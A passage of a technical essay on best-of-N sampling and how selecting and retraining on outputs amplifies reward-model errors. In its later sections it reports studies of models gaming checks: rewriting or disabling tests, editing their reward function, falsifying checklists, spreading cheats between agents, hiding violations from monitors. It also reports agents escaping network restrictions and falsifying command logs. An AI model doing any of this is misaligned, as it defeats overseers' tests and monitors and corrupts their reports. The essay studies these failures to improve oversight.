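| Reward model alone | 79.3% → 71.5% | 11.5% → 8.5% | 17.3% → 1.7% |
| Reward model with penalty | 82.6% → 81.1% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3% → 80.3% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

On GSM8K, the penalty removed most of the decline and raised the peak by 3.3 points. Yu and colleagues highlight a 15.5% improvement, which comes from comparing caution at its best N with best-of-N at N = 512. When both use N = 512, the gain is 9.6 points, or about 13%.

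On the other two benchmarks, the system did better without the reward model. Those results are better evidence that OASST was a bad scorer on those benchmarks than that combining the two signals works.

In a separate GSM8K test, predicting a random network's features instead of the reward model's gave at most 74.9% accuracy at N = 512, compared with 81.0% for caution. A more powerful predictor also did worse, apparently because it learned to predict unfamiliar answers too.

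In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong solution first out of 1,000, even though the solution ignored the required answer format. The penalty moved it to 996th. Some of the gain may therefore come from detecting solutions that ignore the format, which a simple program could also do.

Yu and colleagues prove that caution beats best-of-N in a simplified setting with linear rewards, under strong assumptions. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) gives a more general reason to penalize scores, showing that regularizing best-of-N corresponds to maximizing the worst-case reward over a set of possible scoring errors. In the paper's experiments, a simple penalty based on sentence length did better than earlier regularized versions.

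### Information beyond the scores

None of these methods can work from the scores alone. Suppose the top 2% of letters contain legal threats that anger landlords in one city and get boilers repaired in another. If the reward model gives the letters the same scores in both cities, a rule that uses only scores will give the same N in both, and that N will be wrong in at least one.

Gui and colleagues found the same problem in practice. They tried to use the spread of the top scores to predict which combinations of reward model and task needed a cap. Given one combination that needed a cap and one that didn't, this measure ranked the one that needed it higher only 35.5% of the time, which is worse than guessing. A measure that used true-reward labels ranked the pair correctly 98.3% of the time.

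HedgeTune, budget caps and logged-data estimates rely on true-reward labels. If the labels come from a stronger reward model, the calibration includes that model's mistakes. The chi-squared rule and the quantilizer can run without labels, but their guarantees assume that the scorer is accurate on the reference policy's typical answers. A good choice of β or M also depends on how accurate the scorer is.

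Caution assumes that the scorer makes its worst mistakes on unfamiliar answers and that familiar ones are reasonably safe. If the reference policy breaks its promises in most runs, answers that break promises are familiar, and the penalty for unfamiliarity may fall on honest answers instead.

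## Goal drift when selected outputs are fed back

When the weights stay fixed and every call starts with a fresh context, nothing carries over from one best-of-N call to the next. If the reward model scores threats highly, one tenant may get a threatening letter, but the candidates for the next tenant's letter still come from the unchanged reference policy. Selection can cause goal drift only if the selected answers affect later calls, either through the weights, when a developer trains the model on them, or through the context, when the system includes them in later prompts.

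### Training on the winners

The simplest way to train on selected answers is to fine-tune the model on the best-of-N winners, which papers usually call rejection-sampling fine-tuning. Expert iteration is similar but uses a reward threshold. *Honesty to Subterfuge* (McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues, 2024) describes it as sampling answers to many prompts and fine-tuning on those whose reward is high enough. If no answer to a prompt reaches the threshold, expert iteration keeps none of them, whereas best-of-N still keeps the highest-scoring one.

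Best-of-N distillation aims to train a model whose single draw follows the best-of-N policy π_N. In theory, fine-tuning on the winners achieves this, because the average of −log π(y) over best-of-N answers is lowest when π equals π_N, but it works poorly in practice. In the BoNBoN paper, Gui and colleagues fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter model on the best of eight answers per prompt and saw only a marginal improvement. In *Variational Best-of-N Alignment*, Amini, Vieira and colleagues (2024) got a poor trade-off between reward and KL divergence with the same method.

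BoNBoN trains on the worst of the N answers as well as the best. Best-of-N multiplies the probability of an answer at quantile u by N u^(N−1), so we can calculate how far apart the two answers should move. Going from the reference policy to π_N should widen the gap between their log probabilities by an average of

(N − 1) · ( 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(N − 1) ),

or about 18 nats for N = 8. Training on this gap alone leaves a loophole. The model can make both answers less likely, as long as the worst one loses more, and the probability then goes to other answers. In the experiments it tended to go to very long ones. BoNBoN therefore adds the ordinary fine-tuning loss on the best answers. It reached a win rate of around 85%, close to the 88.9% that best-of-8 can reach, with little change in the length of the answers. Some competing methods nearly doubled the length for a similar win rate.

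BOND, the method of Sessa and colleagues, minimizes a mix of the KL divergences in both directions. D_KL( π_N ‖ π ) is large when the model rarely produces answers that best-of-N would return, and minimizing it alone can spread the model's probability too widely. Minimizing only D_KL( π ‖ π_N ), which is large when the model produces answers that best-of-N would rarely return, can concentrate the probability on a few answers. In a summarization test with N = 8, an equal mix reduced both divergences. Google used a version of BOND to fine-tune its Gemma 1.1 models.

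Amini and colleagues minimize only D_KL( π ‖ π_N ). When they trained a small model to write positive movie reviews, their method produced half of the best trade-offs among the trained models, but running best-of-N at inference still did better.

A model distilled from best-of-N needs only one draw per answer, and it keeps its new behavior after the developer switches off the scorer. It also keeps the effects of the scorer's mistakes. If those mistakes led best-of-N to return too many threatening letters, a model that imitates it well will also write too many, even without selection.

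### Compounding over rounds

A developer can repeat the process by drawing new candidates from the distilled model and distilling again. If training reproduces π_N perfectly each time, the rounds compound as follows.

1. Let u be an answer's score quantile under the original reference policy. After one round of best-of-N, the model writes an answer at or below that quantile with probability u^N.
2. This probability is, by definition, the answer's quantile under the new model.
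3. A second round raises the new quantile to the power N, which gives (u^N)^N = u^(N²). This is the distribution of best-of-N² from the original policy.
4. After k rounds the exponent is N^k, so k perfect rounds of best-of-N equal one round of best-of-N^k.

Sessa and colleagues base an iterative version of BOND on this identity. Four rounds of best-of-10 are equivalent to best-of-10,000, but the developer draws only 40 answers per prompt. The table uses the formulas from earlier sections for KL divergence and the ceiling on rare outputs.

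| Rounds of best-of-10 | Equivalent selection | KL formula (nats) | Ceiling for a one-in-a-million output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Best-of-10 | 1.40 | 0.001% |
| 2 | Best-of-100 | 3.62 | 0.01% |
| 4 | Best-of-10,000 | 8.21 | 1.0% |
| 6 | Best-of-1,000,000 | 12.82 | 63% |

An N that is safe for a single round can therefore be harmful when the developer repeats the round with the same scorer. In the earlier boiler example, best-of-5 is the best choice for a single round and raises the chance of a repair from 39% to 54%. A second round makes the model equivalent to best-of-25 and lowers the chance to 40%. A third lowers it to 14%, even though the reward model's average score rises in every round.

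Sessa and colleagues tested iterative BOND with N = 2 and N = 4, updating the reference model every 1,000 training steps. Its reward-model scores kept rising, while those of ordinary BOND with N = 4, 8 or 16 leveled off. At a given KL divergence, the two versions scored about equally well. These scores don't show when true quality would have begun to fall, and Sessa and colleagues warn that too large an N leads to over-optimization.

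Real training rounds don't reproduce best-of-N exactly. Plain fine-tuning on winners may move the model much less than one full round of best-of-N. But training can also favor answers that best-of-N would not, such as the very long ones that came from training only on the gap between the best and worst answers. If a round makes any answer more than N times as likely, the ceiling in the table no longer holds. Selection at inference also compounds with training, so running best-of-64 on a model that has been through four perfect rounds of best-of-10 is equivalent to running best-of-640,000 on the original.

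### What repeated retraining converges to

People also select outputs that later become training data. The image generator Midjourney makes four images per prompt, and users ask for a larger version of the one they like. The public dataset JourneyDB contains images chosen this way. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand et al., 2024) studies what happens when developers repeatedly train models on such data.

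In one analysis, each round draws K outputs from the current model, and a person picks one with probability proportional to exp(r), where r is the output's reward. This is soft best-of-N with β = 1. The next model learns the distribution of the picks. As K grows, the model's distribution after one round approaches the tilted distribution with β = 1, and after t rounds it approaches the one with β = 1/t. Retraining on people's choices can thus lead to the same policy as KL-regularized reinforcement learning with a penalty that weakens every round, without anyone building a reward model.

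Suppose people prefer one style of letter to any other 73% of the time, which corresponds to a lead of one point. The model initially uses that style 1% of the time. With many candidates per choice, the odds of the style grow by a factor of about 2.7 each round. The style makes up 60% of letters after five rounds and 99.6% after ten.

The paper's central result concerns w = exp(r), which has a largest value w_max. Each round raises the average of w by at least

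((K − 1)/K) · Var(w)/w_max,

where Var(w) is the variance under the current model. The proof is short.

1. Let w̄ be the average of w over the K outputs, and let s² be the average squared difference from w̄. The person picks each output in proportion to its w, so the picked output has an expected w of Σw²/Σw, which equals w̄ + s²/w̄.
2. Since w̄ is at most w_max, the gain is at least s²/w_max.
3. Averaged over all possible draws, s² equals (K − 1)/K times the variance.

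The average of w can't exceed w_max, so the gains and the variance must eventually shrink to zero. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the reward converges to its maximum if the first model gives some probability to outputs near that maximum. If outputs with exactly the maximum reward have a positive probability under the first model, the model converges to its original distribution restricted to those outputs, and even outputs that people liked only slightly less disappear.

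These results assume that the model learns each round's distribution exactly, that preferences never change, and that all the training data are picks from the previous model. The outcome is different if each round also includes data from the original distribution. Let a be the share of the training data that consists of picks. One round multiplies an output's probability under the current model by at most K, so if no output is more than m times as likely as it was originally, then after another round none is more than (1 − a) + aKm times as likely. When a is below 1/K, this recursion never exceeds

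(1 − a)/(1 − aK),

and the logarithm of this number is the paper's bound on the KL divergence. With K = 4 and 20% picks, no output ever becomes more than four times as likely, however many rounds follow. The same argument works for strict best-of-N. With N = 64, though, the picks must make up less than 1.6% of the data, and above that share the bound disappears.

The team tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. In each of ten rounds, a model generated 50,000 images, a simulated chooser kept 2,500, and the model was retrained on those. When the reward was the probability that a classifier gave to "airplane", the model came to produce almost nothing else. In a second test, the reward was the classifier's confidence in whichever class it thought most likely. This reward favored no class explicitly, but the classifier was more confident about some classes than others,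 and the class proportions became increasingly uneven. When the team mixed in real photographs, so that selected images made up a third of the training data, the proportions stayed roughly even and the reward still rose.

Real data may offer less protection if someone manipulates which outputs are selected. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) reports that adding a limited amount of real data did not defend against such manipulation. People's preferences may also shift in response to what models produce. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) analyzes that case and identifies preference drift and loss of diversity as risks.

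### Cheating examples that pass the filter

The retraining theorems describe how a model's outputs change on the task used for selection. A change counts as goal drift only if it also appears on inputs that nobody scored, and the evidence for such changes comes from experiments.

Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) built *Countdown-Code* for this purpose. The model gets a few numbers and must combine them into an expression that equals a target. It can edit two files, one with the problem and one with the test that checks the answer. The proxy reward is 1 if the test passes, and the true reward is 1 if the expression solves the original problem, which a program can check exactly. The model can therefore earn the proxy reward without solving the problem, for instance by rewriting the test so that it always passes.

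The team had OpenAI's o4-mini write about 16,000 solutions and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. About 1.2% of these, or roughly 190, were cheats that o4-mini had produced without encouragement. They fine-tuned smaller models on this data and then trained them with reinforcement learning on the proxy reward.

Without the fine-tuning, only two of eight models learned to cheat during reinforcement learning. With it, several others did too. These models almost never cheated at the start, so a test on the same problems right after fine-tuning would probably have found nothing wrong. Within 100 steps, they began to exploit the test, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct ended up cheating on 96% of problems. When the team removed the cheats from the fine-tuning data and repeated the same reinforcement learning, cheating stayed near zero and the model solved about 78% of the problems, more than under any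 other countermeasure.

The fine-tuning data also affected how the models cheated. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct almost always disabled the test. A smaller Qwen model that had learned to cheat from reinforcement learning alone left the test as it was and changed the target number.

The team then tested whether the behavior carried over to ordinary programming problems from the HumanEval benchmark, with some of the tests visible to the models. Among Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that another model flagged as cheating rose from 3% before any training to 38% after reinforcement learning. The flagged solutions used a new technique, copying expected outputs from the visible tests instead of disabling anything. This fits the definition of goal drift given at the start, although reinforcement learning caused much of the drift.

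Llama 3.1 8B hardly ever cheated, even after fine-tuning on the same data. Some smaller models also rarely cheated at first, so the team fine-tuned three of them on sets of 2,000 examples in which 5%, 10% or 20% were cheats. Cheating started latest with the 5% sets. In Llama 3.2 3B, the cheating rate eventually reached about 80% with all three percentages. In Qwen2.5-3B, it leveled off at about 19% with 5% cheats and at roughly half with 10% or 20%.

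The selection in this experiment was a pass/fail filter on another model's answers. Such a filter cannot remove cheats that pass, and strict best-of-N with the same test would have had the same weakness. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) makes the general point for reinforcement learning with verifiers. If the verifier is the only source of feedback on correctness in the training records, those records cannot be used to tell which accepted answers are correct and which are cheats. Cleaning the data therefore requires a second source of information, such as Countdown-Code's exact check or a record of which files the model changed.

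McKee-Reid and colleagues also tested whether learning to cheat on easier tasks leads a model to cheat in worse ways on others. They used expert iteration to train GPT-4o-mini on up to four tasks in turn, beginning with flattery and moving on to falsifying a checklist. They never trained it on the last task, which let it edit its own reward function. The model had one attempt per sample in the standard version and up to five within one context in the other, where it saw its reward after each low-scoring attempt and reflected on how to do better.

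With single attempts, two of three runs stopped early because the model produced too few high-scoring samples to continue, and no model edited its reward function. With retries, models edited their reward function in two of three runs, though very rarely. Both versions could generate the same number of tokens. The result is suggestive at best, since it rests on three runs of each kind. The tasks also gave a high reward only for cheating, so every example that passed the threshold involved cheating. In ordinary training data, such examples would be a small minority.

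### When the filter makes no mistakes

Even removing every cheat from the training data may not be enough. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, ariana_azarbal, vgillioz and TurnTrout (2025) trained GPT-4o-mini only on honest solutions, and it cheated more afterward. The tasks were programming problems with one incorrect test, which a correct program would fail. A program that treated that test's input as a special case in order to pass was counted as cheating.

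1. The researchers told the model to pass the tests even if this required special cases. With this instruction, it cheated 28% of the time.
2. They drew ten answers per problem and selected honest ones. They then removed any remaining cheats, with the help of a language model and by reading the data themselves.
3. They deleted the instruction from the prompts and fine-tuned the model on the honest answers.

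The fine-tuned model cheated significantly more often than the original on new problems of the same kind. When the researchers kept the instruction in the training prompts, cheating went down.

Their explanation is that the filter checked only the final program, but training also taught the model to reproduce the reasoning before it. Half of the reasoning texts mentioned the tests, and 32% stated an intention to pass them. In one, the model considered adding special cases for the wrong tests before settling on the correct logic. This reasoning does no harm to a user who receives a correct program, but training on it makes the model more likely to think about special cases when nobody has suggested them.

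Another possible explanation is subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from data written by another copy of the same model, even if the data show no sign of the trait. The researchers tested this by training other OpenAI models on the same answers. GPT-4o cheated more afterward, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had already cheated often, cheated less. But every model cheated more than it did when trained on the same answers with the instruction left in, so subliminal learning can't be the whole explanation.

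This doesn't mean that fine-tuning on honest best-of-N answers generally encourages cheating, because the effect depended on generating answers with one prompt and training with another. The final dataset also had only 146 examples, and the researchers say the effect is almost certainly not why current frontier models cheat. Several readers suggested training on the programs without the reasoning, which would test the explanation directly, and the researchers agreed this would be valuable.

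### Training a model for later selection

A developer who plans to use best-of-N after training can account for this during training. *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2024) formalizes the idea. Its objective is the trained model's win rate against the reference model when both use best-of-N, minus the usual KL penalty. The paper proves that the best policy is still a tilted distribution, but with a transformed reward. The transformed reward for an answer is the rate at which this win rate rises as the model makes that answer more likely.

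Without selection, the transformed reward is the score quantile u, so improving an answer by one percentile adds the same reward anywhere in the ranking. With best-of-N and no ties, the same formula gives a reward with slope N² u^(2N−2) near the reference policy. For N = 4, the slope is 16 at the top of the ranking and 0.25 at the median. Improving a mediocre candidate adds little reward because it will probably still lose to another candidate. In experiments, a practical version of the method beat other training methods by 3% to 8% on win rate after selection.

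The approach also works for worst-of-N, where an attacker samples N answers and picks the most harmful one. The developer then trains the model so that even the worst of its N answers is acceptable.

Chow, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2024) apply a similar idea to problems with a pass/fail check in *Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models*. If a model passes with probability q, best-of-N passes with probability 1 − (1 − q)^N. A small increase in q raises this probability by N(1 − q)^(N−1) times that increase. For N = 32, this factor is 6.5 when q is 5% and almost zero when q is 50%, so training for best-of-32 puts nearly all its weight on hard problems.

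The trained models learned to mix their best guesses with more varied attempts. For Gemma 2B, a small Google model, best-of-32 accuracy on competition mathematics problems rose from 26.8% to 30.8%, and the share of problems with at least one correct answer among 32 attempts rose from 60.0% to 67.0%.

A model trained this way probably depends on the selection step more than an ordinary model does. The training doesn't penalize losing candidates, except through any KL penalty, so it puts little pressure on the model to make them accurate or harmless. If the developer later removes the scorer to save money, or replaces it with a different one, users may receive answers that training did not push the model to improve.

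### Selection at every step

The second route to a lasting change is through the context, and it doesn't change the weights. Many systems work in steps. An agent that repairs software, for example, reads a file, edits it, runs a test and decides what to do next. Such a system can apply best-of-N at each step and add the winner to the context, so that the next N candidates all continue from it.

The probability of a complete path is the product of the probabilities of its steps, each given the steps before it. Selecting the best of N candidates at each step multiplies that step's probability by at most N. Over T steps, this can multiply the path's probability by up to N^T, compared with at most N when selecting once among N complete paths. With N = 4 and ten steps, the limit is 4^10, or about one million.

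Suppose an agent can reach a harmful result by taking ten particular steps, each of which it would choose 25% of the time.

| Method | Steps generated | Probability of the harmful path |
|---|---|---|
| One path without selection | 10 | 0.0001% |
| Best-of-4 on complete paths | 40 | at most 0.0004% |
| Best-of-4 at every step | 40 | up to 2.2% |

The last figure assumes that the scorer ranks the harmful step highest whenever it is among the four candidates. The chance of selecting it at any one step is then 1 − 0.75^4, or 68.4%, and the chance of selecting it at all ten steps is 0.684^10, or about 2.2%. Selecting at every step requires no more sampling than selecting among complete paths, but it can make this path more than 5,000 times as likely.

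The effects of selection compound over repeated training rounds and over repeated steps within a context. After several rounds of training, a model keeps its new behavior for every later prompt, whereas the effect of stepwise selection ends when the system clears the context.

### Feedback within a context

A context can also contain scores, and a model that reads them can change its behavior without any selection among parallel candidates. McKee-Reid and colleagues cite two 2024 papers by Pan and colleagues as early evidence that this kind of feedback can lead to reward hacking. They also tested it without any training. In one task, the agent could earn a high reward only by editing a checklist to falsely show that it had done research.

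GPT-4o-mini never did this in 10,000 independent attempts, so the rate per attempt is below 0.03% with 95% confidence. When it could see its reward, reflect and try again, it did this in 2% of runs. Reaching a 2% chance of one success through independent attempts would take at least 67 of them. For more capable models, the share of runs rose from barely above zero to as much as 97%. Unlike best-of-N candidates, each retry in one context responds to the last, so the ceiling of N times the reference probability doesn't apply.

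Vaid studied the same kind of change in teams of agents, all of which used released models with fixed weights. Each agent worked on a programming problem with one faulty test and was told not to cheat. It could open a shared record of its teammates' code, with each submission labeled as accepted or rejected. As described earlier, 94% of agents cheated after seeing an accepted cheat, compared with 4% when the record contained only honest work.

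When a system saves the winner of a selection step for later candidates to read, it leaves a trace much like an "accepted" label. To test whether the label itself mattered, Vaid showed agents identical cheats with different labels. Agents copied an accepted cheat 96% of the time, but only 68% of the time when an added line said that an audit had reversed the acceptance. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents who then saw a cheat in the record still cheated. Correctly rejecting a bad candidate may therefore offer little protection if later candidates can still read it.

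Vaid gives two explanations, and both may be true. Agents may take acceptance as a sign that cheating is allowed. In support of this, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated after reading that code which passes the visible tests is accepted, compared with 4 of 68 who had an empty record and weren't told this. Agents may also learn how to cheat from the record. Every correct program failed the faulty test, so a teammate's cheat was the only example of code that passed. This would explain why agents copied rejected cheats too.

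The change carried over to new problems as long as agents kept their context. When agents that had seen an accepted cheat received a different problem with an empty record in the same conversation, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had been empty. When a new agent continued the work with only its predecessor's notes to read, the gap almost closed (39% compared with 32%).

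Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent could see the code of six neighbors, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round. Three rounds after the first exposure, 30% of the agents were cheating. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, 12% were. But on a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so cheating that spreads within one task doesn't always carry over to the next.

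Models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time. In most experiments, Vaid planted the first cheat, and every task contained a test that honest work could not pass. The results are therefore better evidence of how cheating spreads than of how often it would start in ordinary use.

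## Oversight of systems that select among samples

A company that uses best-of-N to write letters to its tenants can change those letters without changing the language model's weights, either by raising N from 4 to 64 or by replacing the reward model. A safety test that draws one answer per prompt won't detect the change. If the model writes a threat once in 100 draws, the test will measure a rate of 1% both before and after. But if the reward model ranks threats above other letters, raising N from 4 to 64 increases the share of letters that are threats from 3.9% to 47%.

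### Testing the deployed policy

An evaluator therefore has to fix and report every setting that affects what users receive, including N, the scorer, the format of the scorer's input, and the temperature. A higher temperature usually makes rare answers more common, so a harmful-answer rate measured at one temperature gives the wrong ceiling at another. If the system selects in steps, the evaluator also needs the number of steps, since the effects of selection compound.

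The report should also state what happens when no candidate is acceptable. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) describes a system that recommends treatments for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A language model proposes N treatments from a list of 25, and the system picks the best-ranked one among those for which the disagreement in its numerical estimates is below a threshold. If none qualifies, a fallback still produces a recommendation, so the paper describes the threshold as a preference rather than a hard safety constraint. Because there are only 25 treatments, one can calculate the exact probability that the whole procedure recommends each of them. The paper evaluates this distribution, rather than the language model alone, against past records.

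A language model has too many possible answers to check them all, so evaluators have to sample. They should do so at the N that users will get, because tests at a smaller N can miss rare faults. Gui and colleagues prove that a fault affecting only the top share δ of the score ranking can change the average true reward by at most 1 − (1 − δ)^N times the reward's range. For a fault in the top thousandth, this limit is 1.6% of the range at N = 16 and 23% at N = 256.

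Testing a system at the N it uses in deployment takes many samples but is feasible. Suppose a developer wants 95% confidence that best-of-64 returns harmful answers less than 0.1% of the time. About 3,000 returned answers with no harmful one would be enough, which takes 192,000 candidates. The developer could instead test single draws, because best-of-N returns harmful answers at most N times as often as a single draw does. This also takes about 192,000 draws, and someone has to check them all and find none harmful, but the result holds for any scorer. Checking only the 3,000 returned answers is less work, but the developer has to repeat the test after changing the scorer.

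The test should include a comparison without selection. *Ninety-Six Percent Correct* (2026) analyzes the same public best-of-32 data as Gui and colleagues, with a simple length-based rule as an extra scorer. In 30 of the 70 combinations of scorer and task, returning the highest-scoring answer did worse than always returning the answer in one fixed position, such as the seventeenth, with the best position chosen in hindsight. An answer's position has no meaning, so this baseline is a single draw with some luck. If half the answers are right, the luckiest of 32 positions would beat an ordinary draw by four or five percentage points on 500 questions. These 30 results therefore don't prove that selection did harm, but they suggest that the 31 extra samples often helped little.

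### What discarded candidates reveal

An evaluator who sees only the returned answers can mistake a good scorer for a good model. *AlpaSafe* (2026) compares methods for choosing among eight possible paths for a self-driving car. In one test decision, a selector picked the only path of the eight without a recorded safety failure. That path looks fine by itself, but the other seven show that the driving model rarely proposed anything safe in that situation. If each path independently had a seven-in-eight chance of failing, all eight would fail in about a third of such situations, and the selector would have no safe path to choose.

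Best-of-N can return few unsafe answers even when the model writes many. Suppose a model writes an unsafe answer half the time, and a perfect scorer always prefers a safe one. Best-of-8 then returns an unsafe answer once in 256 prompts. Over 1,000 prompts, users would see about four unsafe answers, while the 8,000 candidates would include about 4,000. A developer who keeps the candidates can see what would happen if someone reduced N to save money, changed the scorer or released the weights.

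Discarded candidates also matter in tests for dangerous capabilities, because another user may have a better selector. *ScaleDiag* (2026) studies models that locate items on a computer screen. At least one of eight samples was correct 5.1 to 11.0 percentage points more often than the model's single answer at temperature 0. Picking the most central of the eight points changed accuracy by between −1.4 and +0.3 points, so this selection rule missed nearly all of the available gain. If the task were finding a software vulnerability and a program could check each attempt, an attacker could get the whole gain. *MobileLLM-R2* (2026) tracks a similar gap, pass@16 minus pass@1, while training small models and treats it as capability that later training can use.

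Records of discarded candidates are useful only if they are accurate. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test escaped their network restrictions and broke into parts of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (Gans and Holden, 2026) recounts that the agents expected a check on how they had obtained their answers and looked for ways to defeat it, although OpenAI's grader had no such check. Some developed techniques to falsify a record of their commands.

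In Gans and Holden's economic model, even rare audits can deter misconduct if the evidence survives attempts to conceal it and the agent cannot learn in advance which cases the auditor will examine. A best-of-N system for text answers can meet both conditions fairly easily, because the program that draws the candidates can store them all before scoring and a reviewer can then read a random sample. The conditions are harder to meet with agents that can access the logs.

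### A safety filter followed by selection

Many systems use one model to reject unsafe candidates and another to rank the rest. In *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026) analyze this arrangement, in which the system returns nothing if no candidate passes the filter. They call it safety hacking when the system selects an unsafe answer that passed the filter.

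Suppose 5% of a model's letters are unsafe, and the filter passes a tenth of those and all the safe ones.

1. One draw is unsafe and passes the filter with probability 0.05 × 0.1, or 0.5%.
2. One draw is safe and passes with probability 95%, so about 0.52% of accepted letters are unsafe.
3. Suppose the reward model scores every unsafe letter above every safe one. Best-of-64 then returns an unsafe letter whenever at least one of the 64 candidates is unsafe and passes the filter.
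4. The probability of this is 1 − 0.995^64, or about 27%.

The table gives the share of prompts with an unsafe answer for other values of N.

| N | No filter, scorer favors unsafe answers | Filter, scorer favors unsafe answers | Filter, scorer ignores safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 4 | 19% | 2.0% | 0.5% |
| 16 | 56% | 7.7% | 0.5% |
| 64 | 96% | 27% | 0.5% |
| 256 | over 99.9% | 72% | 0.5% |

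The filter helps at every N, but selection can cancel much of this benefit by favoring the unsafe letters that the filter misses. If the developer halves the filter's miss rate and doubles N to 128, the worst case stays at 27%.

Wachi and colleagues derive the same formula, 1 − (1 − ε)^N, for a model with two possible outputs, where ε is the probability of an unsafe output that passes the filter. In their example, the average errors of the filter and the reward model both shrink toward zero as ε does, so the problem can occur even when both models are accurate on average. With many possible outputs, the result depends on the highest scores. The unsafe share of selected outputs approaches 100% as N grows if there is a score threshold, rising with N, above which the expected number of safe accepted candidates goes to zero while the expected number of unsafe ones grows without limit.

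They then tested real models on 714 adversarial prompts. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote 256 answers to each, Llama Guard 3 filtered them, and a reward model called Beaver ranked those that passed. A separate classifier judged which answers were unsafe. As N rose from 1 to 256, the unsafe share of returned answers rose from 9.1% to 13.4%. With the same candidates and filter but a different reward model, Skywork, the share fell to 6.8%.

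The difference between the two reward models came from how they ranked candidates. At N = 256, every accepted candidate was unsafe in 1.6% of cases, whichever reward model the system used. In a further 11.7% of cases with Beaver and 5.3% with Skywork, the system had accepted both safe and unsafe candidates, and an unsafe one ranked highest. A developer who replaces the reward model therefore has to repeat the safety test, even if the new model only judges helpfulness. The exact rates apply only to harm as this classifier labels it and to prompts meant to elicit harmful responses.

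Softer selection limits how far the unsafe share can grow, but it cannot find the unsafe answers that the filter missed. If κ is the unsafe share of accepted answers, and C is the coverage measure of Huang and colleagues taken relative to those answers, the final unsafe share is at most

κ + √( (C − 1) κ (1 − κ) ).

For κ = 0.52% and C = 2, this is 7.7% at any N. A version of the chi-squared rule keeps C bounded, but with Skywork it returned unsafe answers 8.7% of the time at N = 256. That was more than ordinary best-of-N, because the rule made less use of a ranking that favored safe answers. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* found that softer selection also helped only modestly in robot models. No single setting was best for both safety and task success under every type of scoring error.

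### Monitors that report and monitors that select

The same filter could serve as a monitor that only reports. If 500 of 10,000 single answers were unsafe, it would flag about 450 of those 500. A developer who knows that the filter misses a tenth of unsafe answers can divide the number flagged by 0.9 to estimate how many were unsafe.

Once the system uses the monitor to reject candidates, every returned answer has already passed it. The monitor therefore flags none of them, whether 0.5% or 27% are unsafe. A monitor whose score is only one part of the ranking also becomes weaker evidence, because the winner's curse applies to its safety ratings too.

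The developer can still use flags on the discarded candidates to estimate that 5% of all candidates are unsafe. But measuring the unsafe share of returned answers requires a check that played no part in selecting them, such as human review of a random sample or a second monitor. If the second monitor misses the same unsafe answers as the first, it will also flag none of the returned answers.

Selection still does less damage to a monitor than training. MacDermott explains the difference with an analogy in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, a post about choosing among trained models. If someone asks passers-by to translate a phrase into French, the first to succeed will probably be a French speaker. If a poster offers a million pounds for saying the phrase, anyone can look up the translation, so success is no longer evidence that someone speaks French. Best-of-N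 resembles asking passers-by, because the candidates are finished answers that cannot adapt to the monitor.

MacDermott also considers the objection that aligned models may be rare and detectors weak. If 1% of models are aligned and they pass the test twice as often as the others, a model that passes has only about a 2% chance of being aligned. For the same reason, a best-of-N system with a weak monitor will still usually output a bad candidate if nearly all its candidates are bad.

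### Training against a monitor

In *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, Baum (2026) analyzes the incentives when training uses an imperfect monitor. The agent gets a reward for completing its mission and a penalty if the monitor detects a safety violation. The agent gains from breaking a rule when the extra reward is greater than the expected penalty.

Suppose an agent gains one point for succeeding and loses one if it is caught breaking the rules. It succeeds 30% of the time when it follows the rules and 90% of the time when it breaks them. If the monitor catches half of all violations, breaking the rules earns an average of 0.4 points, compared with 0.3 for following them. If a better monitor catches 70%, breaking the rules earns only 0.2. But if the agent then learns to hide violations so that this monitor catches only 40%, breaking the rules earns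 0.5, which is again more than following them.

In Baum's analysis, more training can therefore make an agent less safe, because the agent comes to treat safety rules as obstacles to get around rather than as evidence of what the developers intended. Separate alignment training may not fix this if the agent can tell it apart from task training and follows the rules only during alignment training. Best-of-N with the same scoring would also favor undetected violations, since they score as high as honest successes, but the next set of candidates would be no better at evading the monitor.

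*Fixed or just hidden?* (2026) shows that a penalty can replace open cheating with concealed cheating on tasks that the agent is not confident it can solve, unless the monitor rarely misses concealed cheating. The number of flags can then fall, so the penalty seems to have worked, and a developer may be unable to tell from the monitor that it hasn't. Repairing the flaws that made cheating possible may not solve the problem either, because developers find those flaws through their monitors. Where a penalty is unavoidable, the paper suggests also rewarding the agent for reporting.

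*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) reports experiments that penalized a model whenever a monitor flagged its output. Some monitors were language models acting as judges, and others were probes, which read a model's internal activations. With either kind, the model consistently learned to reward hack in ways that evaded the monitor. Simulated monitors with lower accuracy but unrelated errors worked better. This suggests that how predictable a monitor's mistakes are can matter more in training than how many it makes.

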